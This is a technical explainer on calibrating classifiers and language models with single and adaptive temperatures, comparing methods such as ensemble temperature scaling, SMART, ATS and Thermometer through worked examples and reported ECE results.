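If labels for the new data are unavailable, one can refit the temperature on the old examples, giving more weight to those that resemble the new inputs. According to *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, this requires that a given input has the same chance of each label as before, and that the old data cover the full range of new inputs. A calibration set with only clear skies would fail the second condition if the new images were heavily clouded.

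All these tests change the inputs. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that earlier work has neglected changes in the labels, such as replacing one official label per example with the full range of answers from human annotators. When annotators split 60 to 40 on an example, a temperature fitted using one official label is fitted to a different target than one fitted using the split.

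More flexible corrections have the same problem if they learn only from the old data. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) studies networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. Its formula predicts the best temperature from the properties of the old and new graphs, with an average error of 0.11 on temperatures that ranged from roughly 0.5 to 3. Corrections that treat each node separately failed in the same direction as a single temperature when fitted only on the old graph. They helped only where the change affected some nodes more than others.

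## When and how to give each input its own temperature

The classifier in the worked fit gave every answer 95% confidence and was right 80% of the time, so its best temperature was 2.12. Suppose it has the hidden errors described in the first section, so that it is right on 95% of short texts and 65% of long ones, and the two kinds are equally common. The single temperature of 2.12 still lowers every answer's confidence to 80% and brings the ECE to zero, but the classifier is now underconfident by 15 points on short texts and overconfident by 15 points on long ones.

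The short texts needed no correction, which means a temperature of 1. The long texts needed

$$T = \frac{\ln 19}{\ln (0.65/0.35)} \approx 4.76$$

With these two temperatures, the classifier's confidence is 95% on short texts and 65% on long ones, which matches its accuracy on both. Adaptive temperature scaling extends this by giving each input $x$ its own temperature, $T(x)$. As with a single temperature, the predicted classes and the accuracy stay the same.

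What can change is which answers have the highest confidence. Say a company accepts answers with at least 90% confidence and sends the rest to a person. Out of 1,000 texts:

| Correction | Confidence on short texts | Confidence on long texts | Accepted | Wrong among the accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 95% | 1,000 | 200 (20%) |
| One temperature, 2.12 | 80% | 80% | 0 | – |
| Two temperatures, 1 and 4.76 | 95% | 65% | 500 | 25 (5%) |

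With a single temperature, lowering the threshold to 75% would make the company accept all 1,000 texts again, with the same 200 errors, because the texts all have the same confidence and no threshold can separate them.

Using two temperatures instead of one lowers the average NLL from 0.50 to 0.42 and the Brier score from 0.32 to 0.28. ECE doesn't reflect this improvement because it is zero in both of the last two rows.

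### How temperatures reorder answers

A single temperature divides every logit difference by the same number, which preserves the order of inputs by confidence when there are two classes but can change it when there are more. Suppose a five-class classifier gives one input 60% for the top class and 10% for each of the other four, and gives another input 55% for the top class and almost all of the remaining 45% for the runner-up. At $T = 2$ the first input's confidence falls to 38% and the second's to 53%, so the classifier is now more confident about the second. Raising the temperature lowers the top class's probability more when it has many weak competitors than when it has one strong competitor.

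Joy, Pinto and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration*, measured how temperature scaling affects the ordering of answers by confidence. They rejected the least confident answers first, tracked the accuracy of the rest as they rejected more, and used the area under the resulting curve as a score. For a ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller relative of ImageNet, the score was 79.8 without a correction, 79.6 with one temperature for all images and 81.3 with a temperature for each image. On CIFAR-100 the three scores were 94.0, 93.6 and 94.0. The single temperature improved calibration but made the ordering slightly worse, and the adaptive temperature avoided that loss. These differences are small, and on Tiny-ImageNet the scores without an adaptive temperature varied by about two points between training runs.

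A badly fitted $T(x)$ can also rank answers in the wrong order. In a two-class problem, an answer with 95% confidence drops to 73% at $T = 3$, which puts it below an 80% answer whose temperature is 1. If the first answer really was safer, the company now accepts the wrong one. A single temperature doesn't change the order when there are two classes.

### What a temperature can depend on

The simplest design sorts inputs into known groups, such as short and long texts, and fits one temperature to each group by the usual procedure. Researchers have mostly looked for designs that don't need groups, because developers often don't know in advance which inputs are hard. These designs compute $T(x)$ from the logits or from the network's internal activations. (For language models, the temperature can also vary by task or by token.)

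A formula that uses only the difference between the two logits can't give short and long texts different temperatures, because that difference is 2.94 for every text. The same limitation applies to every two-class classifier, including an LLM judge that accepts or rejects. The logit difference determines the classifier's confidence, so a temperature computed from it can differ between a 95% answer and a 70% answer, but not between two 95% answers.

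With more than two classes, two inputs can have the same confidence but different probabilities for the other classes. For example, a ten-class classifier might give two inputs 60% confidence each, with 38% on the runner-up for one input and about 4% on each of the nine remaining classes for the other. The classifier might well be right more often on inputs like one of these than on inputs like the other, and a temperature that depends on all the logits can allow for that.

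Another possible signal is the absolute level of the logits, which the softmax ignores. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification? (2025)* describes a method that derives each input's temperature from its energy, $-\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$. Adding 10 to every logit lowers the energy by 10 but doesn't change the probabilities, so two inputs with the same confidence can have different energies. To tune this method, developers need the usual calibration set and a second set of images unrelated to the task.

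### Mixing three sets of probabilities

Zhang, Kailkhura and Han (2020), in *Mix-n-Match*, wanted a correction that preserves accuracy, needs few labels and can still fit complicated errors. Their ensemble temperature scaling averages the tempered probabilities, the original ones and an even split over all $K$ classes:

$$p_k = w_1 \, \text{softmax}_k(\mathbf{z}/T) + w_2 \, \text{softmax}_k(\mathbf{z}) + w_3 \, \frac{1}{K}$$

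The weights are non-negative and add up to one. Developers fit $T$ and the three weights together on the calibration set by minimising a loss such as NLL. Only three of these four numbers are free, because any two weights determine the third. The predicted class stays the same because the even split favours no class and the other two parts rank the classes identically.

The formula is the same for every input, but its effect varies with confidence in a way that no single temperature can match. This lets it calibrate the classifier in the previous section, which was right on 90% of its 99% answers and 60% of its 60% answers. A mixture with 80% of the weight on the probabilities at $T = 0.8$ and 20% on the even split turns 99% into 90% and leaves 60% at 60%. The low temperature raises the 60% answers by about as much as the even split lowers them, but it can barely raise the 99% answers, so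 the even split brings those down.

In this two-class case the mixture still can't reorder answers, so it would leave the short and long texts at 80% each.

### A small network that reads the logits

In *Parameterized Temperature Scaling for Boosting the Expressive Power in Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration*, Tomani, Cremers and Buettner (2021) let a small neural network choose the temperature. For each input, the method works as follows:

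1. Sort the logits from largest to smallest and keep the top ten.
2. Feed them to a network with two hidden layers of five units each, which outputs one number, $T(x)$.
3. Divide all the logits by $T(x)$ and apply the softmax.

Sorting the logits hides which class each one belongs to, so the network can't learn, for example, that dogs are harder to classify than cars. It can learn only from how the scores are distributed. The layer sizes imply 91 parameters: 55 in the first hidden layer, 30 in the second and 6 in the output. The classifier stays frozen, and the training loss is the Brier score, the squared distance between the temperature-scaled probabilities and the true labels.

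Tomani and colleagues tested nine combinations of network and dataset, with 5,000 calibration images for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 12,500 for ImageNet. Over the five ImageNet networks, the average ECE was 3.26% with one temperature, 1.64% with the mixture of Zhang and colleagues and 1.28% with the small network. The mixture, which has four fitted numbers, thus achieved most of the improvement over a single temperature. On three of the five networks, it came within 0.05 points of the small network. The gap was largest on MobileNetV2, a compact design for phones, where one temperature raised ECE from 2.98% to 5.91%, while the mixture gave 2.94% and the small network 1.43%.

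To check whether the network needed its hidden nonlinearity, they also tested a purely linear version with the same number of parameters. Its average ECE was 1.36%, so the nonlinearity made a difference of less than 0.1 percentage points.

### The margin between the top two logits

*Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2026) computes each input's temperature from only one number, the margin $m$, which is the largest logit minus the second largest. The method, SMART, feeds $m$ to a network with one hidden layer of 16 units. A function keeps the output positive, and SMART then adds 0.1, so the temperature can't fall below 0.1. The network has 49 parameters however many classes there are.

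They support the choice of the margin with a bound. Suppose we want an input to have confidence $\hat p$, and write $S = 1/\hat p - 1$. The softmax formula then requires that the other $K-1$ classes contribute exactly $S$ relative to the top class. The runner-up contributes $e^{-m/T}$ and none of the others contributes more, so

$$e^{-m/T} \le S \le (K-1)\,e^{-m/T}$$

For a target above 50%, solving for $T$ gives

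$$\frac{m}{\ln\left((K-1)/S\right)} \le T \le \frac{m}{\ln(1/S)}$$

With ten classes, a margin of 3 and a target confidence of 80%, the temperature must lie between 0.84 and 2.16. With two classes, the margin and target determine the temperature exactly. The largest logit alone gives no bound, because the other logits could be anywhere below it. Guo, Tao and colleagues write that the interval narrows as the margin grows, but by their formula the interval widens in proportion to the margin.

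The bound also takes the target confidence as given, so it doesn't show whether the margin predicts how often the model is right on similar inputs, which is the hard part of calibration. The paper's ImageNet experiments are better evidence. They compared the same kind of network trained on six different signals, and the margin had the lowest ECE on all five classifiers. For ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, the ECE was 0.48% with the margin, 0.75% with the confidence alone and 0.97% with all the logits. A single temperature for all inputs, fitted with the same loss, gave 3.08%. So nearly all of the improvement came from letting the temperature vary with some measure of how sure the model was, and using the margin instead of the confidence alone added about a quarter of a percentage point.

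SMART's loss is a smoothed version of ECE:

$$L = \sum_{b=1}^{15} \pi_b \left( \sqrt{(\hat p_b - \hat a_b)^2 + \delta^2} - \delta \right)$$

Each answer counts partly towards several neighbouring bins, with less weight in bins further from its confidence. $\pi_b$ is the share of the total weight in bin $b$, and $\hat p_b$ and $\hat a_b$ are the weighted average confidence and accuracy in that bin. The square root, with $\delta = 0.001$, behaves like the absolute value but has no kink at zero, which makes training steadier.

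The argument for this loss is that minimising NLL can make ECE worse. When the margin network was trained with NLL for a ViT-B/32, NLL kept falling for all 80 rounds, but ECE began to rise after round 30 and ended 8% higher than at that round. This can happen because minimising NLL matches average logits (the matching condition in the previous section), which isn't the same as matching confidence to accuracy when there are more than two classes.

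But a loss built from ECE misses the same errors as ECE. A single temperature of 2.12 brings ECE to zero on the short and long texts combined, so training would not push the network to give them different temperatures, even if it had each text's length as an input. Such a loss also gives SMART an advantage when methods are compared by ECE with 15 bins, as Guo, Tao and colleagues did. With NLL as the loss, SMART's ECE on ViT-B/16 was 3.62%, hardly better than the 3.73% of a single temperature. With the Brier score as the loss, it was 0.80%. That result is more persuasive than the headline figure, because the Brier score isn't a version of the measure used to compare the methods.

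### A temperature from the network's features

The method of Joy and colleagues uses the classifier's features, the activations from which the last layer computes the logits. Unlike the designs above, it could therefore give different temperatures to two inputs with identical logits. For example, a text's features might well reflect its length even when its logits don't.

1. An encoder compresses the features of each input into a short code. It is half of a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn to compress data and reconstruct it.
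2. For every class, the method learns a bell-shaped distribution over the codes, so that each class forms a cluster.
3. It computes how likely the input's code is under each of the $K$ distributions. A typical picture of a dog is likely under "dog", whereas an odd one is unlikely under every class.
4. A small network turns these $K$ log-likelihoods into the temperature.

The training loss is the sum of the autoencoder's loss and the NLL of the tempered probabilities, and all parts train together on the calibration set. Training took less than a minute on one graphics card for most of the datasets tested. The number of parameters grows with the width of the feature layer and the number of classes, so this method has many more parameters than SMART, which has 49.

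Joy and colleagues explain that a classifier should not learn its own temperature during training. It gets nearly all the training examples right, so it would learn to be confident everywhere. Training examples are unsuitable for fitting a single temperature for the same reason.

The learned temperatures looked sensible. They were generally higher for animal pictures in CIFAR-10 than for vehicle pictures, which are easier to tell apart. Joy and colleagues also averaged the features of two classes in varying proportions. The temperature rose midway between "automobile" and "bird", where no real picture belongs, but it was high all the way from "cat" to "dog", perhaps because something between a cat and a dog is a plausible picture.

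On a ResNet-50 trained on Tiny-ImageNet, ECE fell from 7.6% with one temperature to 4.5% with adaptive ones. The gains on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were mostly under one percentage point and often within the variation between training runs. For one CIFAR-10 network trained on the Brier score instead of NLL, both corrections increased the calibration error, measured with equal numbers of answers in each bin, from 1.5% to 1.9% with one temperature and 1.6% with adaptive ones.

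Adaptive temperatures helped only a little when the images were digitally damaged. On damaged CIFAR-10 images, they lowered the ResNet-50's ECE from 12.7% with a single temperature to 10.9%. On damaged CIFAR-100 images, they lowered it from 11.8% to 11.7%. The method can give an unusual input a higher temperature, but it has no labels for such inputs from which to learn how high the temperature should be.

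### How the designs compare

Here are some of the reported results. ECE depends on the bins and the trained network, so values can be compared only within a row. For instance, the two ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet start from different ECE values because they were trained separately.

| Temperature depends on | Dataset and network | ECE before | One temperature | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 5.8% | 3.8% | 3.0% |
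| Features | Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 8.9% | 7.6% | 4.5% |
| Ten largest logits | CIFAR-100, VGG19 | 13.0% | 3.6% | 0.8% |
| Ten largest logits | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 6.3% | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| Margin | CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 17.5% | 5.6% | 1.4% |
| Margin | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 3.7% | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| Margin | ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 5.6% | 3.6% | 0.5% |

All of these figures come from the papers that introduced the methods, and independent tests are scarcer. When Guo, Tao and colleagues compared SMART with older methods, they retested the small network of Tomani and colleagues. The network had a lower ECE than a single temperature in 25 of 26 combinations of dataset and classifier. This is good evidence for giving each input its own temperature, since they had no stake in that method's success. In the same experiments, the network's ECE on ViT-B/16 ranged from 0.8% to 5.7% depending on the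 loss used to train it, and at the upper end it was worse than a single temperature.

On sketches of the ImageNet classes, SMART lowered the ECE of a ResNet-50 from 22.3% to 0.9%, but a single temperature was enough to lower it to 2.1%. In the previous section's tests, temperatures fitted to clean images did far worse than that on damaged images, so the calibration sets here probably included sketches. If they did, we learn little from these results about how either method handles a new kind of image without labelled examples. Guo, Tao and colleagues warn that SMART can perform worse when it has no examples of the new data.

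The largest independent benchmark, *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), doesn't settle which design is best because it included no network that predicts a temperature for each input. It tested dozens of corrections, including single temperatures and the mixture of Zhang and colleagues, on nearly 2,000 combinations of dataset and model, mostly with tabular data and some with images. Standard machine-learning models, such as boosted decision trees, were not competitive when trained to map old probabilities to new ones. A flexible correction therefore also needs a structure suited to calibration.

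*CalArena* scores methods by how much they improve NLL or the Brier score, while Guo, Tao and colleagues rely mainly on ECE. NLL and the Brier score are better guides for a developer who accepts answers above a threshold, because they improve when a correction helps separate reliable answers from unreliable ones. ECE suits the narrower question of whether answers given 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time on average.

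### When one temperature is too coarse

A single temperature is a sensible starting point, and its remaining errors should determine whether a more elaborate method is needed. To find them, one can compare average confidence with accuracy on labelled examples not used to fit the temperature, both at each level of confidence and within groups that might differ, such as topics, text lengths or data sources.

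Some gaps will appear by chance. If the classifier reports 80% and a group has 100 labelled examples, its observed accuracy has a standard error of four points. The 15-point gap on long texts would clearly exceed chance variation, but a five-point gap would not. A group needs about 250 labels for a five-point gap to equal two standard errors. Among 20 groups, about one will show a gap of two standard errors or more by chance, so it is worth drawing a second sample from any surprising group before correcting for it.

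The pattern of the gaps indicates which design to try:

- If the gaps depend on the level of confidence, for example because only the most confident answers are overconfident, the mixture of Zhang and colleagues may be enough. A temperature computed from the margin or the logits is the next step.
- If answers with the same confidence are right more often in one group than in another, the correction needs information about the group. A separate temperature for each group is easy to fit and to inspect.
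- If the groups are unknown or too numerous, a temperature from the network's features is an option, but it needs the most data and the most checking.

The demand that a model be calibrated within many groups at once has a name, multicalibration, and methods of its own.

### Labels and overfitting

More flexible corrections need more labels. Tomani and colleagues refitted their small network on smaller parts of the ImageNet calibration set. With 2,500 images, it still had a lower average error than the mixture and about half the error of a single temperature. With 1,250 images, a single temperature's ECE was 29% lower than the network's, and the mixture's was 60% lower. The network has only 91 parameters, so even nearly 14 images per parameter were too few. In their work on matrix scaling, Berta and colleagues found something similar on 104 two-class datasets. A correction with an extra squared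 term did about as well as simpler ones with few calibration examples, and better with many.

Guo, Tao and colleagues report that SMART works with as few as 50 labelled examples, although every method performed poorly on ViT-B/32 with very little data. They also report that a single temperature stopped improving at a moderate number of labels, while SMART continued to improve. This last result is more useful for planning how much data to label, because labels beyond a few hundred do little to improve a single temperature but can still improve an adaptive one.

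Separate temperatures for groups have a similar problem. The long texts need a temperature of 4.76, but with 100 labelled long texts, an accuracy estimate one standard error too high or too low would give 3.5 or 7.1. Splitting the data into groups also makes it more likely that some calibration set contains no errors, which pushes the fitted temperature towards zero. If a classifier has a 3% error rate and a developer splits 500 examples evenly over ten groups, there is about a 91% chance that at least one group contains no errors. SMART's minimum temperature of 0.1 gives little protection, since it still allows the logits to grow tenfold. Laplace smoothing within each group, or a minimum of 1 if the classifier is known to be overconfident, would be safer.

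### Checking an adaptive temperature on groups it has not seen

An adaptive temperature can learn a pattern that holds only for the inputs in its calibration set. Suppose it learns from news articles that long texts are hard and need a high temperature. It may then lower the confidence on long contracts too, even if the classifier handles them well. A random test set drawn from the same news articles would not reveal the mistake, so the test data should include whole groups of inputs that were not used for calibration.

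1. Set aside one or more complete groups, such as all texts from one source.
2. Fit a single temperature, the mixture and the adaptive temperature on the same calibration set from the remaining groups.
3. On fresh examples from the familiar groups, compare NLL and the Brier score, and also confidence minus accuracy within each group.
4. Make the same comparison on the groups set aside.
5. If people will act only on confident answers, compare the error rates among accepted answers, with each correction accepting the same share of inputs.

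The fifth step matters because corrections change confidence by different amounts, so with a fixed threshold, one correction could have a lower error rate just because it accepts fewer inputs. In the example of the short and long texts, accepting half of the inputs gives an error rate of 5% with two temperatures. With one temperature, every answer has 80% confidence, so the company would have to pick half at random, and 20% of those would be wrong.

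If the adaptive temperature performs better than the single temperature on the familiar groups but worse on the others, a developer can use it for the familiar kinds of input and keep the single temperature for everything else. If it performs better on neither, the extra parameters add ways to fail without any benefit.

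## Calibrating language models after fine-tuning

A language model is a classifier whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, usually tens of thousands of them. It computes a logit for every token at each step, so temperature scaling works as it does for any other classifier. But someone who asks a chatbot a question wants to know how likely the answer is to be right, and an answer usually spans several tokens and can be worded in many ways.

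### The next token and the answer

A model has next-token calibration if the probabilities it gives to tokens match how often those tokens come next. When it gives its top candidate a probability of 70%, that candidate should be the actual next token 70% of the time. Calibration here is measured against what people wrote, so a well-calibrated model can still repeat common mistakes.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, studied calibration of the answer, which they call semantic calibration. A model might name the capital of France with "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", and no single token's probability gives its confidence in Paris. They measured that confidence by sampling:

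1. Ask the model the same question 50 times, sampling from its unaltered probabilities.
2. Reduce each reply to a short answer, with a simple text search for most maths replies and a second language model for the rest.
3. Take the most common answer as the model's answer, and its share of the replies as the confidence.

If 35 replies amount to Paris, 10 to Rome and 5 to Berlin, the model's answer is Paris with 70% confidence.

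Ordinary temperature scaling is easiest to apply to multiple-choice questions, where the letter is the whole answer and so the two kinds of calibration coincide. For example, in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) fitted a temperature of 3.3 for Google's Gemma 3 12B on two-option questions about the latitudes of cities. This temperature lowers a confidence of 99% to 80%.

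### How fine-tuning and reasoning affect calibration

Developers first train a base model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, then fine-tune it into an assistant, often in two stages. Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token training on example replies. Preference training makes the replies people prefer more likely, either through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards such replies, or through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse replies. By 2023 several groups, including OpenAI in its GPT-4 technical report, had found that base models were fairly well calibrated and that this later training made their calibration worse.

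Nakkiran and colleagues tested this more widely, in over 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of maths problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence, and small models did about as well as large ones. The fine-tuned models were often miscalibrated, typically overconfident. In one family based on Mistral-7B, the base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version also trained with DPO. This result, though from a single family, suggests that the training objective matters more than fine-tuning itself.

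The training objective affects calibration. Suppose that for some type of question, answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30%. A model that minimises NLL should give A a probability of 70%. If training instead gives one point for each right reply, a model that gives A probability $p$ has an expected reward of $0.7p + 0.3(1-p)$. This is 0.58 at $p = 0.7$ and reaches its maximum of 0.7 at $p = 1$, so the reward favours answering A every time.

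Base models have no incentive to be overconfident. If a model were 70% confident on questions it got right 60% of the time, it could lower its negative log-likelihood loss by making every wording of its most likely answer somewhat less likely. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in their sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They assume, with only partial proof, that pretraining finds all such adjustments that are easy to learn. Because a model writes one token at a time, it can make this adjustment only if it can predict its final answer before it starts writing.

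That condition fails with chain-of-thought reasoning, where a model works through a problem in writing before it answers. This made the base models underconfident on maths problems. On grade-school problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but it often had only a modest lead over the others. If the most common answer gets 60% of the replies and is right 98% of the time, the model is underconfident by 38 points. Part of this gap comes from the definition, because confidence describes a single reply, while accuracy describes the most common answer among 50 replies, which can be right much more often than a single reply.

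Fine-tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on grade-school problems and overconfident on competition problems. A single temperature can't correct both, which is one reason to let the temperature vary.

### A temperature for every token

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, proposed a temperature for every token. Most tokens in a reply are grammar and connecting words, and they suspected that one temperature for all tokens would fit those and leave the model overconfident about the few tokens that carry facts. Their method, ATS, adds a small network called a head to a finished chat model:

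1. Run the model on a text and keep its last hidden state, the list of numbers from which it computes the logits, at each position.
2. Feed these states to one extra transformer layer, which outputs a number $\tau$ for each position and can draw on earlier positions.
3. Multiply all the logits at that position by $e^{\tau}$.

The temperature is therefore $e^{-\tau}$, which is always positive, and the ranking of candidates for the next token stays the same.

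The head learns from a loss that treats right and wrong predictions differently. For a true token $y$, probabilities $p_k$ after the correction and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens,

$$\ell = \begin{cases} -(1-\alpha)\log p_y & \text{if the model's top token is } y \\[4pt] -\dfrac{\alpha}{V}\displaystyle\sum_{k=1}^{V} \log p_k & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The top line is weighted NLL. The bottom line is lowest when all tokens have equal probability, so a wrong prediction always pushes the temperature up.

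An adaptive head trained only on negative log-likelihood (NLL) could learn to raise the confidence of wrong predictions. Suppose a model gives 30% to a wrong token, 29% to the true one and 1% to each of 41 others. A temperature of 0.5 lowers the NLL by raising the true token to 47%, but it also raises the wrong token to 51%.

A higher weight $\alpha$ favors lower confidence. Suppose the model is right on 70% of a group of tokens and spreads its remaining probability evenly over a large vocabulary. The loss is then lowest at a confidence of 95% for $\alpha = 0.1$, 70% for $\alpha = 0.5$ and 61% for $\alpha = 0.6$. This is only a rough guide, because real models don't spread their probability evenly, but it fits the choice of 0.5. Xie and colleagues found that 0.6 was slightly better on one benchmark and worse on another.

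They trained the head on Alpaca GPT-4, a collection of varied instructions with GPT-4's replies. A prediction counts as right if it matches GPT-4's token, whether or not the statement is true. Training took six hours on one graphics card for a seven-billion-parameter model, and the head lengthened each pass through the model from 1.04 to 1.12 seconds.

The tests used three chat models and three benchmarks: MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects; TriviaQA, which asks for short facts; and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. For free replies, the confidence was the average probability of the reply's tokens. These were the ECE values:

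| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy | No correction | One temperature | ATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | MMLU | 47% | 29.8% | 27.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-2-7b | TriviaQA | 59% | 22.1% | 18.7% | 6.9% |
| Llama-2-7b | TruthfulQA | 32% | 50.7% | 49.2% | 19.7% |
| Qwen-7b | MMLU | 57% | 14.1% | 9.3% | 5.0% |
| Qwen-7b | TriviaQA | 50% | 27.2% | 26.9% | 25.4% |
| Qwen-7b | TruthfulQA | 23% | 37.2% | 31.3% | 16.5% |
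| Llama-2-13b | MMLU | 53% | 22.8% | 17.5% | 9.2% |
| Llama-2-13b | TriviaQA | 68% | 15.0% | 6.5% | 6.1% |
| Llama-2-13b | TruthfulQA | 37% | 48.4% | 44.3% | 19.2% |

Adaptive temperature scaling (ATS) roughly halved the error on MMLU and TruthfulQA compared with using a single temperature. On TriviaQA, it clearly helped only one of the three models. For Llama-2-13b, ATS gave a Brier score of 0.200 on TriviaQA, which was no better than applying no correction and worse than the 0.185 from a single temperature.

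The comparison also favours ATS because Xie and colleagues fitted the single temperature with NLL but trained ATS with a new loss. When they trained the ATS head with NLL instead, its ECE on MMLU with Llama-2-7b was 22.6%, compared with 27.0% for the single temperature and 12.5% for the full method. Most of the improvement in that case therefore came from the new loss and not from letting the temperature vary. A single temperature fitted with the new loss would have been a fairer baseline.

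### A temperature for a task without labels

The usual procedure for fitting a temperature needs labelled examples from the task, which developers often don't have when they use a language model for something new. Shen, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Thermometer*, train a small network to predict the temperature from the prompts alone. It learns from a collection of other tasks that do have labels:

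1. Take a batch of prompts from one task and compute the language model's features for each, meaning the activations just before the logits.
2. Let the small network turn each prompt's features into a positive number, and average these numbers to get the task's temperature.
3. Apply that temperature to the whole batch, compute the NLL from the labels and adjust the network.
4. Repeat with other tasks.

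A mild penalty discourages temperatures far from 1. For a new task, a developer collects prompts without answers and averages the network's outputs on them. The average becomes more stable with more prompts. The method slows the model by about 0.5%.

Free-form answers need an extra step. Shen and colleagues show the model its own reply, ask whether the reply is correct, and calibrate the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The training label is "Yes" if the reply's wording is close enough to a reference answer, so the method calibrates the model's agreement with that measure of similarity.

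They tested the method on Llama-2-7b, training on 56 MMLU subjects and testing on the remaining one, for each subject in turn. For free-form answers they used MRQA, a group of reading-comprehension datasets. The average ECE was:

| Method | Labels from the test task | MMLU | MRQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | None | 26.0% | 12.7% |
| Confidence that the model states in words | None | 31.5% | 13.0% |
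| One temperature from other tasks | None | 11.9% | 7.1% |
| Thermometer | None | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Temperature fitted to the test task | All | 6.2% | 2.9% |

On MMLU, using a single temperature taken from other exam subjects gave about three quarters of the improvement that Thermometer did. On MRQA, the difference between the two methods was within the margin of error. They also performed about equally on 23 tasks from BIG-bench, a more varied collection, but with another model, FLAN-T5-XL, Thermometer did better on 20 of the 23.

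On MMLU, Thermometer outperformed a temperature fitted to the task's own labels when there were fewer than 30 labels. With more labels, fitting a temperature directly is probably better. Thermometer also needs a reasonable number of training tasks, and its performance improved most sharply between five and ten. A Thermometer network trained on Llama-2-7b also gave useful temperatures for the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions, which saves computation.

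Thermometer predicts a temperature from prompts alone, so it can't account for everything that affects calibration. If two companies give a model the same questions but one grades the answers more strictly, the model's accuracy will differ between them, but Thermometer will predict the same temperature for both.

Another approach is to change the model itself. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that an existing model may have no single temperature that suits every domain, but that training could produce a model that has one. Their method fine-tunes the model to predict right answers while adjusting a multiplier and an offset for each token to maximise the entropy of its predictions on held-out inputs, which need no labels. In tests on four models of seven or eight billion parameters, they report better calibration on unfamiliar domains than with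 other training methods. But maximum entropy means extreme underconfidence, so the method relies on the accuracy objective to keep entropy from rising too far. Because the method changes the weights, it can also change the answers, whereas applying a temperature to multiple-choice logits never does.

### Whether finer temperatures help

More recent results are less favourable to fine-grained temperatures. Shen and colleagues had already found that Thermometer worked slightly but consistently better when it averaged temperatures over a task than when it gave each prompt its own. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) tested adaptive temperatures on classification tasks where human annotators disagree. It computed a temperature for each input from four features of the logits and compared this method with a single temperature in eight settings. The adaptive method improved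 calibration in none of them and sometimes made it worse, for example raising ECE from 11.6% to 13.1% for one text classifier. Features of the logits reflect the model's uncertainty, which was only loosely related to how much the annotators disagreed.

Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) challenge ATS most directly in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*. They sampled several replies to short factual questions from three newer chat models, grouped the replies by meaning and computed the confidence in each meaning in seven ways. A single fitted temperature gave better calibration than ATS and better separated right answers from wrong ones. Their explanation is that a flexible head, unlike a single temperature, can lower its loss by fitting the many filler tokens, which carry little information about whether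 the answer is right.

This doesn't contradict the results on MMLU, where each answer is one letter. Xie and colleagues had noted that they did not test confidence in meanings.

Changing the temperature doesn't change the order of the tokens, but it can change the most common answer when several wordings share a meaning. Suppose a model starts its reply with "Lyon" with 40% probability and with "Paris", "It's" or "The" with 20% each, and the last two always lead to Paris. The model then answers Paris 60% of the time and Lyon 40%. At a temperature of 0.5, which is common in this kind of research, it answers Lyon 57% of the time and Paris 43%.

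### Ideal and learned temperatures in speculative decoding

Speculative decoding offers another test of token-level temperatures. It is a way of making a large language model write faster. A small draft model proposes several tokens in a row, and the large target model checks them all in one pass, which takes much less time than generating them one by one. The check rejects some proposals in such a way that the final text has exactly the same probabilities as if the target model had written it alone. If the target gives a token probability $p(x)$ and the draft gives it $q(x)$, the chance of accepting a proposal is

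$$\sum_x \min\big(p(x), q(x)\big)$$

If the target model assigns two tokens probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the draft model assigns them 60% and 40%, the acceptance rate is 60% + 20% = 80%. Applying a temperature of about 0.29 to the draft model would turn its 60% into 80% and raise the acceptance rate to 100%.

Liu, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Draft Calibration for Speculative Decoding*, found that draft models are generally underconfident relative to their target models. Even when both models ranked the same token first, the draft model gave it a lower probability than the target did. Lowering the draft model's temperature typically let the target accept 5% to 10% more tokens per check, and the best temperature varied little between maths, code and chat.

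They then asked how much a separate temperature for each token could add. For the ideal case, they looked at the target's probabilities and picked the best of six temperatures at every position. They also trained small heads to predict the temperature from the hidden states of the draft model. The table shows the number of tokens per check in a replay of stored text, for three pairs of target and draft models:

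| Draft temperature | GPT-OSS-120B, EAGLE-3 | GPT-OSS-120B, DFlash | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, DSpark |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 3.07 | 3.63 | 4.07 |
| One for each task | 3.51 | 4.08 | 4.48 |
| Trained head | 3.51 | 4.11 | 4.48 |
| Ideal for each token | 4.06 | 4.76 | 4.92 |

The ideal temperatures would add a larger improvement than the single temperature did, but the trained heads achieved almost none of it. Adding the target's most recent hidden state to the input made no real difference.

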